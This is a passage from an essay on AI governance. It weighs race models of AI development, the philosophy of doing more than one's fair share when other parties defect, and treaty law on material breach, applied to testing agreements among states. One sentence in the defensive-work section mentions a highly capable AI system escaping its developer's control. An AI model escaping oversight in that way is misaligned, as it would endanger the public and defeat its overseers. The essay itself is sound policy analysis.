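The assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model imply that one team would lower the risk by openly committing to complete safety, although the model is often cited as a reason not to hold back alone. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case themselves. With five teams, the careful one almost never wins, the other four race among themselves, and the risk falls from 80% to about 75%. The effect is much larger with two teams. The rival then has enough of an advantage to be more careful, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82 and the risk falls from 50% to about 12%.

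Restraint backfires if it lets a team win that would be careless no matter how far ahead it was. Suppose one team's AI would be safe with probability 90% and another's with probability 50%, and each team is equally likely to win. The risk of disaster is 30%. If the careful team pauses and the careless one wins, the risk rises to 50%. Companies tend to make the argument in this form, as Anthropic has done about its own safety policy, and it depends on the company being right that it is the careful one.

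In a later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race by completing many rounds of work, and in each round safe development costs more and takes longer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes them favour speed more, and above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off.

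*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what one developer's restraint would achieve. In the model, three labs choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When they race, each lab spends 50% of its compute on this research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows the effect of slowing down to various levels, by one lab alone and by all three.

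| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' response | Catastrophe risk if it acts alone | Catastrophe risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab's restraint helps in every row, and its rivals also slow down a little, but the benefit is less than a third of what a common rule would achieve. The risk levels should not be taken as estimates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan's results are sensitive to it.

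When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up rather than slow down too. Each rival's odds of winning improve, which has two effects. The contest among the remaining labs gets closer, so each gains more from speed, but each also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan shows that with *n* labs, the second effect outweighs the first only if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times what each lab would keep anyway. That multiple is 3 with three labs and 15 with five, so modest restraint by one developer is more likely to make the others speed up when there are more labs.

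The type of restraint also matters. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five American AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to monitor and audit their models. The accord does not limit how fast they develop those models. In Gan's model, such an agreement can lower the risk through better safety work, but each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

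Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a common rule. In their model, two firms continually adjust their speed and can see each other's progress. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium they find is a race. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and if it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. A firm can then pause alone and rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. Since only the leader's capabilities create danger in this model, a pause by the firm that is behind does not directly reduce the risk.

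The two kinds of model give opposite results on openness. With two teams and *μ* and *e* equal to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at 50% when nobody knows anyone's capabilities and 67% when everybody knows everyone's. Teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by taking fewer safety precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival reacts. This second model is more realistic, because frontier developers do respond to each other over months and years.

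Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took more risks when they fell behind. If developers behave the same way, a compliant one that slows down may reduce the pressure on its rivals to take risks but increase the pressure on itself.

### Why the rest of the plan may have to change

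If one developer abandons a joint plan, keeping as close to it as possible may not be the best response for the others. A general reason is the theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved and named in 1956. Suppose the best possible outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot hold, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best anyone can do.

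The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river and is also a monopoly. In the best outcome, the factory would face competition and pay for its pollution. A monopolist already produces less than it should, to keep its price high. If the government can't break up the monopoly, a tax that charges the factory for the full damage may cut its output too far and leave people worse off than a smaller tax or no tax would.

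Suppose all five AI developers are supposed to delay each release by three months for testing, but one refuses. The longer the other four wait, the less risky their models become, but the further ahead the defector gets and the more dangerous its models become. The figures below are again invented.

| Delay by the other four | Risk at each of the four | Risk at the defector | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
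| None | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| One month | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Two months | 0.7% | 4% | 6.7% |
| Three months | 0.5% | 6% | 7.9% |

A three-month delay is best when everyone complies, giving a total of 2.5%, but two months is better when there is one defector. If the defector ignored its lead, three months would still be better than two, and a longer delay might be better than three.

The theorem does not show which way to adjust, so it cannot justify giving up, which is the worst choice in the table. It does mean that a compliant party should recalculate, which requires some idea of how the defector will respond. A party that wants to do less has a motive to assume the worst about that response.

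### Extra effort that still works

Compliant parties can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing work that reduces the danger from everyone's models without slowing their own. The clearest example is defensive work, such as fixing software flaws before attackers find them, screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a pathogen, and preparing hospitals and power grids to recover from an attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists incident response and recovery, along with evaluation and monitoring, among the functions that international coordination can support.

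In the five-developer example, the total risk was 4.9% with the defector at 3%, and the other four could not bring it back to 2.5% however carefully they tested their systems. Defences that stopped half of all would-be catastrophes, whoever caused them, would bring it down that far. Whether defences could be that effective is uncertain and probably depends on the threat. A vaccine works against a pathogen wherever it came from, but it's harder to say what would stop a highly capable AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

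Compliant parties can also build safety tools and give them to everyone, including the defector. A defector that would not pay for a tool may still use a free one if using it takes little time. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

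Some AI safety tools are harder to separate from the dangerous technology. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful, so sharing the method helps a rival compete. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the safer areas for rivals to work on together include common protocols and ways of verifying what AI developers are doing. Another limit is that labs may respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk in Gan's model.

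When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can run the tests that the developer skipped. This turns a weakest-link problem into something closer to a best-shot problem, since one competent tester is enough. Governments already pool such work, as in the joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes that Bucknall and colleagues mention. Late testing is a poor substitute for testing before release, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, but hospitals, software companies and governments can still learn from it what to prepare for. Outside testing doesn't help with models that a developer keeps to itself or chips that it hasn't reported.

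The last kind of extra effort is help for parties that are unable to comply. In the International Task Force's volume, Heather Baser finds that most developing countries lack the capacity to carry out decisions made in international negotiations on public goods. Under weakest link, helping the weakest party is worth more than any further effort by the strong. If the fifth developer is a small company that can't afford to test, the other four can restore the 2.5% total by each paying a quarter of its testing bill, which is probably much easier than cutting their own risks by another three quarters. Money would not have the same effect on a developer that can afford to test but prefers not to.

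## Whether compliant parties must do more than their fair share

Suppose ten children are drowning in Singer's pond, and each of the ten adults there could rescue all of them. Each adult's fair share is one child, but nine adults walk away. The tenth rescues one child and then has to decide whether she has done enough.

Singer would have told the tenth adult to keep going. His 1972 essay on famine relief considers the objection that if every well-off person gave £5, nobody would need to give more, so a conscientious person has no duty to give more either. As Finley recounts in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023), Singer answered that giving more than £5 would still prevent more suffering, and took that to settle the matter. Kugelberg and Stemplowska call this the "makes-no-difference view", because the tenth adult's duty is the same whether the others left by choice or a fallen tree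 blocked their way to the shore. Non-utilitarians can accept this view too, if they think that people must save lives when they can do so with a reasonable sacrifice.

Philosophers use "taking up the slack" to mean doing the work that shirkers leave undone. L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller all deny that justice requires this, but for different reasons that need separate replies.

### Murphy's ceiling on sacrifice

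In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy objects that utilitarianism makes unfair demands on those who comply with it when others don't. He argues instead that each person separately has a duty not to harm others, while the duty to help belongs jointly to everyone in a position to help, and each person owes only a fair portion of it. The demands on someone who complies therefore "should not exceed what they would be under full compliance" (quoted in Fukuma, *Should We Take Up the Slack?*, 2022). Murphy calls this the compliance condition. If all ten adults had stayed, each would have had the trouble of one rescue, so the tenth adult has no duty to go to more trouble than that.

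Murphy applies his principle even to emergencies. He imagines two children in a shallow pond and two possible rescuers, one of whom refuses to help. In his view, the other has no duty to save the second child. But anyone willing to save the first would very likely want to save the second too, and Murphy thinks she should not try to rid herself of that motive. If she stopped at one, her indifference would show "an appalling character", and he suggests that this explains our horror more than any belief that she acted terribly wrongly. Schwenkenbecher quotes these passages in *Bridging The Emissions Gap* (2013). Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy more leniently, as saying that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies but would apply to repeated ones. The quoted passages fit the stricter reading better. The difference matters little for AI, since testing models is a continuing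 task that the principle would cover on either reading.

One reply is to accept that individual duties are portions of a joint duty but recalculate them whenever circumstances change. If five of the ten adults leave, each of the remaining five must rescue two children. Murphy would have to keep the portions that applied when all ten were present, and it's hard to say why that moment should determine them, since adults might arrive at the pond one by one over several minutes.

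Stemplowska develops this reply in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* (2019), which is about states that refuse to take in refugees. She points out that people often need help only because somebody did wrong. If other people's wrongdoing could never add to our duties, we would have to help children orphaned by a flood but not children orphaned by murder. She also borrows an example from Victor Tadros. Suppose one of ten adults quickly rescues all ten drowning children without any noticeable burden to herself. If each adult's duty stayed fixed at one rescue, the other nine would still have a duty to save a child when none was left in the water, so duties must depend on what remains to be done.

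The example refutes the idea that a fair share is a fixed quota. It is a weaker objection if a fair share is a ceiling, which is how Schwenkenbecher describes Murphy's view. On that view, people must do as much good as they can without sacrificing more than they would if everyone complied. When no children are left to save, the duty lapses but the ceiling doesn't change. Murphy still has to explain why a duty that shrinks when others do more can't grow when they do less. He argues that a larger duty would be unfair to the person who complies.

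Requiring a compliant party to do more than its fair share would be unfair to it, but others are affected too. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, compares the two outcomes that remain when others shirk. Either the compliers bear a slightly greater burden than they should, or people in need suffer far more than they should. An impartial observer who cared about fairness would choose the first. This seems right when the extra burden is small, but the argument applies less clearly when the burden on the complier is also severe.

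*The limits of nonideal duties* (Chahboun, 2024) defends Murphy's account against three common objections to fair shares, and argues that fair shares may require as much help for third parties as a duty to take up the slack would, or even more. This makes sense if the limit is on sacrifice rather than on results. If the tenth adult could save all ten children by throwing a single rope, she would have to do so, because it would take no more effort than saving one. A fair share can also be large. Suppose that ending some disaster would take 15% of every rich person's income, and that a moderate defender of slack-taking thinks nobody has to give more than 10%. Murphy's principle would then require more than the moderate view does.

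Chahboun also argues that fair shares set a limit on duties, and that defenders of slack-taking tend not to give one. Fukuma makes a similar complaint about Stemplowska, who holds that people must take up the slack when the burden is "reasonable" but doesn't say how large a burden that is.

### Miller on whose responsibility it is

Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) describes a situation much closer to AI commitments than the pond case is. Many parties could avert a harm by acting together, and each knows its fair share, but some shirk although they could comply. His examples include fishing quotas and national targets for greenhouse gas emissions.

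In the passages that Fukuma quotes, Miller says that justice requires you to do your fair share, "neither more nor less". Once you have done it, the remaining injustice is the responsibility of those who didn't comply, "and only theirs". This depends on the non-compliers being able to bear responsibility. If a fallen tree blocks nine of ten rescuers, the tenth has to save all the children, because the tree can't be responsible for any of them. But if the nine walk away, they are still responsible for nine of the children, and Miller thinks that simply moving their duties to somebody else would fail to treat them as responsible agents.

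Miller thinks the tenth adult has a humanitarian obligation to rescue the remaining children if she can do so without excessive sacrifice. If she refused, the children could complain, though less strongly than they could about the other nine adults. But he doesn't think she has a duty of justice to rescue them, so nobody may force her to. Cohen thinks the extra rescues are beyond the call of duty, and that the children would have no complaint against her if she refused.

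The philosopher Anja Karnein replies that Miller conflates the tenth adult's relationship to the children, who need help that she can give, with her relationship to the nine who left. She may have a serious grievance against the nine, and they may remain fully responsible for what they failed to do, but neither fact determines what she owes the children. Similarly, we don't usually refuse to treat a stabbing victim just because the attacker is responsible for the wound.

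Finley explains how responsibility can stay with the shirkers while the complier's duty grows. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults could each easily save one. One adult does nothing, and the other just manages to save both. The first adult has wronged the child he should have saved, and also the other adult, by leaving her his share of the work. Finley calls the second wrong "burden dumping". On this account, the unfairness comes from the first adult's conduct, not from a moral principle that requires the second to save both children.

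In a harder version, the complier can't save everyone. Three children are drowning, and I could save two as easily as the other adult could save one. I save none, she saves two with tremendous effort, and the third dies. Finley holds that only I have wronged the third child, since she did all anyone could ask of her. Likewise, a compliant party that covers part of a shortfall doesn't become responsible for the rest.

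Finley's real-world example is migrant rescue in the Mediterranean. In 2013, a boat carrying about five hundred migrants sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing more than three hundred. Italy's navy then began a rescue operation credited with saving some two hundred thousand people in a year. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost, but critics faulted the EU operation that followed for concentrating on border control. Italy had a complaint against its partners, in addition to any the migrants had.

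Shirkers sometimes try to excuse themselves by pointing to each other. Suppose six children are drowning and three adults can each save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three while the other two do nothing. Each of those two can truthfully say, "If I alone had helped, you would still have had to save three, so I added nothing to your burden." Two states that abandon the same AI agreement could make the same excuse. On Finley's account, the excuse fails for both because each should have been willing to do its part, and a culpable failure counts as burden dumping if, together with similar failures by others, it is enough to leave compliers with more than their share.

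### Whether taking up the slack invites more shirking

According to Finley, Cohen worries that someone inclined to contribute may hold back once they know that people with "tenderer consciences" must make up the difference. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when they are protected from the consequences.

Part of Finley's answer is that nobody can avoid wrongdoing in this way. Expecting something of a person can mean predicting that they will do it or holding that they ought to. If I predict that you will shirk, I may have to do more, but you still ought to do your share. Finley concedes that a person who knows shirking is wrong may still be tempted to do it.

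In *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, Chahboun makes the worry more precise by comparing it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In an example with invented numbers, two states each value some protection at 10 units. It costs 6 units in total, and either state could provide it alone.

| | B contributes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
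| **A contributes** | A: 7, B: 7 | A: 4, B: 10 |
| **A defects** | A: 10, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by not contributing, whatever the other does. Here, A does better by contributing if B won't, because it gets 4 rather than 0. But if B knows this, it can defect first and leave A to carry the whole burden. B does best if it makes its defection irrevocable, for instance by dismissing its model evaluators and closing their laboratory. If both states do this, nobody provides the protection. A state that accepts a duty to take up the slack can end up in A's position even when self-interest alone would not put it there, because others can count on it to act.

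Chahboun concludes that a duty to do more than one's fair share is workable in fewer situations than its defenders assume, because it encourages parties to commit hastily to defecting. Chahboun also concludes that it may not be a duty of justice, since such duties depend on reciprocity, which the incentive to defect first undermines.

Both are reasons to be careful when designing an agreement and when announcing what one will do if others break it. They matter less once others have defected. The tenth adult can't bring the nine back by letting the children they left drown, and a reputation for letting children drown would be useful only if the nine cared about the children. How often people exploit generosity is a separate, empirical question.

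Compliant parties could try to discourage free-riding by making their own efforts conditional on what others do. Schwenkenbecher accepts that withholding a contribution can be right if it persuades others to contribute and secures fair cooperation in the long run. She argues that it is wrong when something of great moral importance is at stake and withholding will probably just lead everyone to keep doing too little. Her example is Australia, which promised to cut its emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020 whatever others did, by up to 15% if other countries made substantial commitments, and by 25% if there was an ambitious global deal. The offer gave others a reason to act, but it also meant that Australia would do much less than its fair share if they didn't.

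### Where the duty stops

Some defenders of the duty, who judge actions only by their results, think compliant parties must do everything that defectors leave undone. Finley takes a more limited view, on which the number of rescues a person must perform depends on four things: their abilities, how much need there is, how much they can reasonably be required to sacrifice in total, and how much of the need others can be expected to meet. A defector leaves more need for everyone else to meet, but doesn't increase their abilities or the limit on what they must sacrifice.

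The burden on compliers is the hardest of these to judge, partly because it tends to grow. Fukuma notes that a first rescue may only wet the rescuer's clothes, while by the third an exhausted rescuer might drown. Fukuma therefore treats taking up the slack as a duty that compliers may decide for themselves whether to fulfil, though those affected can ask for their reasons and blame them if the reasons are poor. This view has some appeal for states, which rarely know in advance how burdensome an extra commitment will be. But the growing burden doesn't quite support it, because the danger of a third rescue is no reason to skip a second that is still easy.

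Stemplowska defends an enforceable duty to do more than one's fair share only where people are in dire need. She doubts that members of a university department have a duty to mark exams their colleagues have failed to mark, or that parents who tidy up after a school event have a duty to do the share of those who don't stay.

Philosophers also disagree about whether unfairness itself reduces the duty, apart from the extra burden. Murphy denies that it is unfair, in the ordinary sense, to ask compliers to do more, because the principle requires the same of everyone. Horton answers in *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) with a story about a prisoner who agrees to a month of extra work in return for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden demands another month's work before handing over the rations, and adds that he treats all the prisoners this way. The warden is still being unfair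 to all of them, and a principle can likewise be unfair to everyone who complies with it.

Murphy's limit is absolute, but Horton thinks the objection from unfairness is weak when the extra burden is small and grows stronger as the burden rises, until it may outweigh even a large benefit to others. On his view, unfairness doesn't entitle the tenth adult to refuse to get her clothes wet a second time, but it might give her a good objection to giving up her career. Karnein thinks this unfairness doesn't weigh against the duty at all, and Finley is inclined to agree. On this view, it counts against the shirkers when we work out what they owe the people who covered for them.

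An example with invented figures shows where Horton and Karnein differ. Suppose a state can be morally required to spend at most $100 million a year on protecting foreigners from some danger. Its fair share is $30 million, but a defector has raised the bill to $90 million. On Karnein's view, the state must pay because $90 million is below the limit, but it has a complaint against the defector about the extra $60 million. On Horton's view, the $60 million counts both as a cost and as an unfairness, so the state may be entitled to spend less.

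Suppose an earthquake had disabled the other state. Nobody would be shirking, and the objection from unfairness would seem to disappear. If Horton is right, compliant parties may therefore owe more when another party is unable to comply than when it refuses, though the people at risk need help just as much in both cases. An example from Kugelberg and Stemplowska counts against this. Five people are in hospital because someone deliberately infected them with rabies, and five because they stumbled on an infected dog. The first five have been wronged, but all ten should have an equal chance of prompt treatment. Karnein's view fits this judgement better, but it leaves conscientious parties more exposed, because their only protection is the general limit on how much any party must sacrifice.

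### What defectors owe those who covered for them

If defectors wrong the parties that make up their shortfall, those parties have a moral claim to compensation. Suppose Arden, Brenia, Cove and Dara agree to divide the inspection budget according to national income, and Brenia's share is $30 million. Brenia pays only $20 million although it could pay in full, and Arden adds $10 million to keep the inspectors at work. Brenia then owes Arden at least $10 million.

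Stemplowska considers what happens if the shirker also pressures the complier into doing the work. In her example, a state called Slacker could protect some refugees itself but forces a state called Fair, which has already done its share, to take them in. It would be wrong for Fair to resist if that would leave the refugees without protection. Slacker still wrongs Fair, both by leaving it the extra work and by coercing it, and Fair can claim compensation for each. Likewise, if Brenia threatened Arden with tariffs to make it cover the missing $10 million, Arden could claim compensation for the threat as well as the money.

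Compensation can take the form of reduced obligations instead of cash. In climate policy, Schwenkenbecher suggests that a state that has cut its emissions faster than its fair share required could cut them more slowly later, or pay less towards helping countries adapt to a warmer climate. Under an AI agreement, Arden might similarly pay less into the inspection budget in later years while Brenia paid more.

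A defector may never repay the states that take on its share. Schwenkenbecher argues that this affects how much extra a state can take on, but doesn't remove its duty to take on what it can. A rich state can wait years for repayment, but a poor one might have to cut its own health spending while it waits, and so may reach its limit much sooner.

A party that was unable to comply is in a different position, because Finley holds people responsible for dumping burdens only if they had a fair opportunity to do their part. This means they could recognise what they ought to do, could bring themselves to do it, and faced no coercion or similar obstacle. A government with no trained evaluators may still have reason to thank those who helped, but it has done nothing that would require it to compensate them.

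### How philosophers have applied this to climate policy

Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, argue that countries willing to cut their emissions have a reason to make up for countries that aren't, because dangerous climate change violates human rights, though other reasons could outweigh this one. They accept that this would be unfair to the countries that step in, but deny that the unfairness is decisive. They reply to the objection that extra cuts would be ineffective by arguing that nobody has made the empirical case for it and that, even if somebody did, countries could make up the shortfall in other ways.

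Schwenkenbecher goes further, arguing that states with enough money and technology should cut emissions by more than their fair share, within the limits of their capacity. Her argument concerns the shortfall before 2020, when countries' pledges left annual emissions 8 to 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above the level that would give a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The case was urgent because failure would be a serious injustice to the victims, many of them poor or not yet born, and later efforts probably could not fully undo the damage.

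Schwenkenbecher distinguishes two complaints about unfairness. The first is that extra cuts would put a state at a disadvantage relative to states that do nothing. She rejects this because even doing its fair share would put the state at such a disadvantage, so the complaint would also justify doing less than that. Hohl and Roser also reject it, as does Miller. The better complaint is that the state bears a burden it would not have had if everyone had done their part. Schwenkenbecher accepts that this is unfair, but thinks the unfairness to future victims can be greater. She argues that fair shares should guide long-term arrangements but can wait when the chance to prevent the harm is about to pass.

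She also questions whether Murphy's argument applies to climate change at all, because it concerns the duty to help, whereas a country that emits greenhouse gases contributes to the harm. Hohl makes the same point about individuals in *Climate Justice*: the usual objections to taking up the slack are about generosity and may not apply to a duty to avoid harming people.

### When one state keeps testing and another stops

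These philosophers wrote about poverty, refugees and the climate, so applying their arguments to AI takes some extra steps. Suppose two countries, Arden and Brenia, have agreed to test every frontier model before release. Arden spends $200 million a year on testing its own models. Brenia stops testing, though it could afford to continue, and its developers publish their models for anyone to download. For another $60 million a year, Arden could test Brenia's models itself and help hospitals and software companies around the world prepare for the dangers it finds.

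Arden's duty to test its own models is mainly a duty not to endanger other people. Brenia's defection doesn't obviously weaken that duty, just as a neighbour's drunk driving doesn't give anyone else permission to drive drunk. Murphy's ceiling doesn't excuse Arden, because it limits only the duty to help. The complaint about relative disadvantage doesn't excuse Arden either, because people in Cove and Dara have not agreed to face a greater risk from Arden's models if Brenia defects.

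Some of Arden's duties, such as sending Brenia its test results, may rest only on their agreement. Whether Brenia's breach releases Arden from those duties is partly a legal question. But Arden would have a duty to do the testing that keeps its models from helping someone build a pathogen even if there had never been an agreement.

Duties not to harm can become stricter because of what others do. In Stemplowska's example, I may pass a glass of water to a thirsty person, but not if I have just seen you poison it. Suppose Arden's models often exchange instructions with Brenia's, and Arden's testers used to assume that Brenia's models had passed their own tests. Now that Brenia has stopped testing, Arden may have to test how its models behave when another model sends them dangerous instructions. This extra work is part of Arden's own duty not to cause harm, so Arden can't refuse it on the ground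 that it has already done its share.

A long delay can raise the total risk by letting Brenia get further ahead, which might give Arden one good reason to test for less time. But Arden would need evidence that a shorter delay protects people, and a grievance against Brenia isn't evidence of that.

The extra $60 million is different because it would protect people from models that Arden didn't build, so the debate about slack applies to it. The table shows what each view implies about the part that protects people outside Arden, assuming Arden can pay it without great hardship.

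| | Must Arden spend the extra money? | May others force it to? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | No, though it would be admirable | No |
| Murphy | No, if this means sacrificing more than under full compliance | No |
| Miller | Yes, as a humanitarian obligation | No |
| Fukuma | It may decline, but must be able to justify this | No |
| Horton | Probably, since the cost is small beside the danger | Not discussed |
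| Stemplowska | Yes, if people are in dire need and the cost is reasonable | Yes |

Miller, Horton and Stemplowska would all probably tell Arden's government to spend the money, and Fukuma would expect a good explanation if it didn't. The four disagree mostly about whether other states could compel it to do so.

Murphy asks people to sacrifice only until they are no better off than they would be if everyone complied. The adults at the pond are in no danger themselves, but Brenia's untested models endanger Arden's people too. Arden is therefore already worse off than it would be under full compliance, so Murphy's formula, taken literally, requires it to sacrifice nothing for foreigners. Compliant parties would have to do less for each other as a defector put them all in greater danger. This odd result is a reason to doubt that a formula designed for charity works for shared dangers.

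The pond case also differs from AI in that the children are certainly drowning, while Brenia's models might never hurt anybody. But a small chance of an enormous harm can be as serious as a certain smaller one. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Such estimates are very uncertain for AI, so Arden would have to decide how much to spend before knowing whether the need was real. It has some reason not to wait for proof, because the damage, as with Schwenkenbecher's emissions gap, could be irreversible once thousands of people have copies of a dangerous model.

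Arden's duty to take up the slack would be stronger, and the usual objections to it somewhat weaker, if Arden had helped to create the danger, for example by selling Brenia the chips that its developers use, knowing that they had stopped testing. The design of the agreement may also matter. David Owen, whose work on refugees Stemplowska discusses, argues that members of a group that fails to enforce fair shares acquire an obligation to do more than their own share. On that argument, states that agreed to a testing pact with no penalties would share responsibility for the slack it leaves. Stemplowska thinks that the victims' need is probably enough by itself to explain the duty.

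If Arden pays, Brenia owes it compensation, but the amount is debatable. Brenia might have been able to test the same models for $40 million, because its developers know how they built them. Finley holds that shirking is wrong because of the burden it imposes on others, which suggests that Brenia owes whatever Arden reasonably had to spend, not just what Brenia saved.

### What governments owe their own citizens

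A government is in a somewhat different position from an adult at a pond, because it spends other people's money and may risk their lives. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, observes that when states protect the rights of foreigners, they raise the money through compulsory taxes and sometimes send soldiers or aid workers into danger. Even if we all share a responsibility to protect other people's rights, it doesn't follow that a state may force us to fulfil it.

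The debate over taking up slack hardly matters when the people at risk live in Arden. Miller describes protecting its own citizens' rights as one of a state's primary functions. If a model from Brenia helps someone attack Arden's hospitals, Arden's government can't excuse itself to the patients by saying it had done its fair share and the rest was Brenia's responsibility. Its duty to its own citizens alone may require it to spend much of the extra $60 million.

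Miller asks what citizens could reasonably agree to let their state do for people elsewhere. They might well agree to help after floods and famines, because any region could need such help one day and the burden on each person is moderate. But the burdens of military intervention can be heavy and uneven, the other side may retaliate, and the citizens who bear those burdens can't expect anyone to rescue them in the same way. Miller thinks they would want to decide on each intervention separately.

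Testing Brenia's models seems closer to disaster relief. If Arden has 100 million people, $60 million a year costs each of them 60 cents, and they benefit from the results. Punishing Brenia is closer to intervention, since Brenia's retaliation might fall mainly on workers in one export industry. A government could therefore have good grounds to pay for testing without a special mandate, but still need its citizens' clear support before starting a trade war over other people's safety.

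Much of the work needed to protect Arden's own people would also protect everyone else. Once Arden has found a dangerous flaw in one of Brenia's models, it can warn Cove and Dara with very little further sacrifice, provided the warning doesn't also tell attackers how to exploit the flaw. Even Murphy's principle would require Arden to send the warning, because under that principle people must do whatever good they can without further sacrifice.

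## Whether one party's breach releases the others

When a partner breaks its commitments, a government may care more about whether it is allowed to do less than about whether it must now do more. Whether it is allowed to do less depends on why it had the duty in the first place.

Some promises are made in exchange for others. Suppose two neighbours agree that one will water the other's plants in May and get the same favour in June. If the first lets the plants die, the second doesn't have to water anything in June. Other promises are made to a whole group. If the residents of a building promise one another to report gas leaks and one of them hides a leak, the rest still owe each other their reports. Residents also have a duty not to leave the gas on, even if they never promised not to.

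A mutual compute cap is like the bargain over the plants. Arden limits its training runs because Brenia limits its own, and might never have agreed otherwise. A duty to report chips is more like the promise about gas leaks, though it also involves some exchange, since each state gives up some secrecy partly to see what the others have. The duty to test one's own models would exist even without a treaty, like the duty not to leave the gas on.

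### What the Vienna Convention allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for treaties between states. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow its rules and regard them as law.

A breach does not end a treaty automatically. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can terminate, suspend or leave a treaty only on a ground that the treaty or the Convention provides. Article 60 makes another party's material breach such a ground. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without legal justification or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A hidden data centre would probably qualify, unlike a chip report that arrives a week late.

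If a treaty has only two parties, the victim of a material breach may terminate or suspend all or part of it. If a treaty has more than two, each party has narrower options, so that one dispute need not end an agreement that still works for the others.

| Who reacts | On what condition | What Article 60 permits |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties together | They agree unanimously | Suspending or terminating the treaty, either towards the defector or among everyone |
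| A party that the breach specially affects | The breach affects it differently from the rest | Suspending the treaty between itself and the defector |
| Any party except the defector | The breach radically changes every party's position regarding its own further performance | Suspending the treaty for itself, towards everyone |

The last row covers what the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, calls interdependent obligations. *State responsibility* (International Law Commission, 2001), its commentary on a later set of rules, gives the examples of a disarmament treaty and a nuclear-free zone, where each party's performance depends on that of all the others. The Commission wanted to keep the category narrow, because even under such a treaty some breaches do not affect the other parties' performance. The commentary also mentions a right to terminate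 in these cases, but the Convention gives a single party only the right to suspend.

Before suspending, a party must notify the others, explain its reasons and, except in cases of "special urgency", wait at least three months, which may be long enough to finish a frontier training run. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and either can start a conciliation procedure if they haven't reached one after twelve months. A party that learns of a breach and behaves as though it accepts the situation may lose the right to react.

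Suspension also has a drawback for the party that uses it. Under Article 72, it releases both sides from their treaty obligations to each other while it lasts, so Arden would free Brenia as well as itself. During the suspension, neither may do anything that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

### Applying Article 60 to three AI commitments

Suppose Arden, Brenia, Cove and Dara have signed a treaty that caps every training run at 10^26 operations and requires each state to report its chips and test its own models. Brenia then secretly trains a model with ten times the permitted compute.

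Arden has a good case for suspending the cap, even towards Cove and Dara, which have done nothing wrong. Brenia's run is so large that it could give Brenia a lead that defeats the purpose of everyone else's restraint. Arden's case would be weak if Brenia had exceeded the limit once by 2%. Between these extremes, Arden would have to judge for itself whether the breach was serious enough, at least until a court or conciliator reviewed it.

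Arden may not want permission to exceed the cap. The Commission observes that suspension is often of little value to the injured state, which may mainly want the other side to comply again. Arden would also add to the total risk if it responded to one oversized model by building another.

Now suppose that Brenia keeps to the cap but leaves a data centre out of its reports. To stop reporting to Brenia without the others' agreement, Arden would have to show that the breach specially affects it. The Commission's example of a special effect is illegal pollution at sea that reaches the beaches of a few states. A hidden data centre may threaten Arden, Cove and Dara about equally, in which case none of them is specially affected. The three could agree unanimously to stop sending Brenia their reports, but they would still owe reports to each other. Arden could try to argue that reporting is interdependent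 because no state would reveal its chips unless the others did. But Arden's reports are still useful to Cove and Dara, whatever Brenia conceals.

If Brenia stops testing, it is even harder to see how this radically changes Arden's position, since Arden's tests still protect people just as well. Article 43 is a further obstacle because it provides that ending or suspending a treaty does not impair any duty a state would have under international law anyway.

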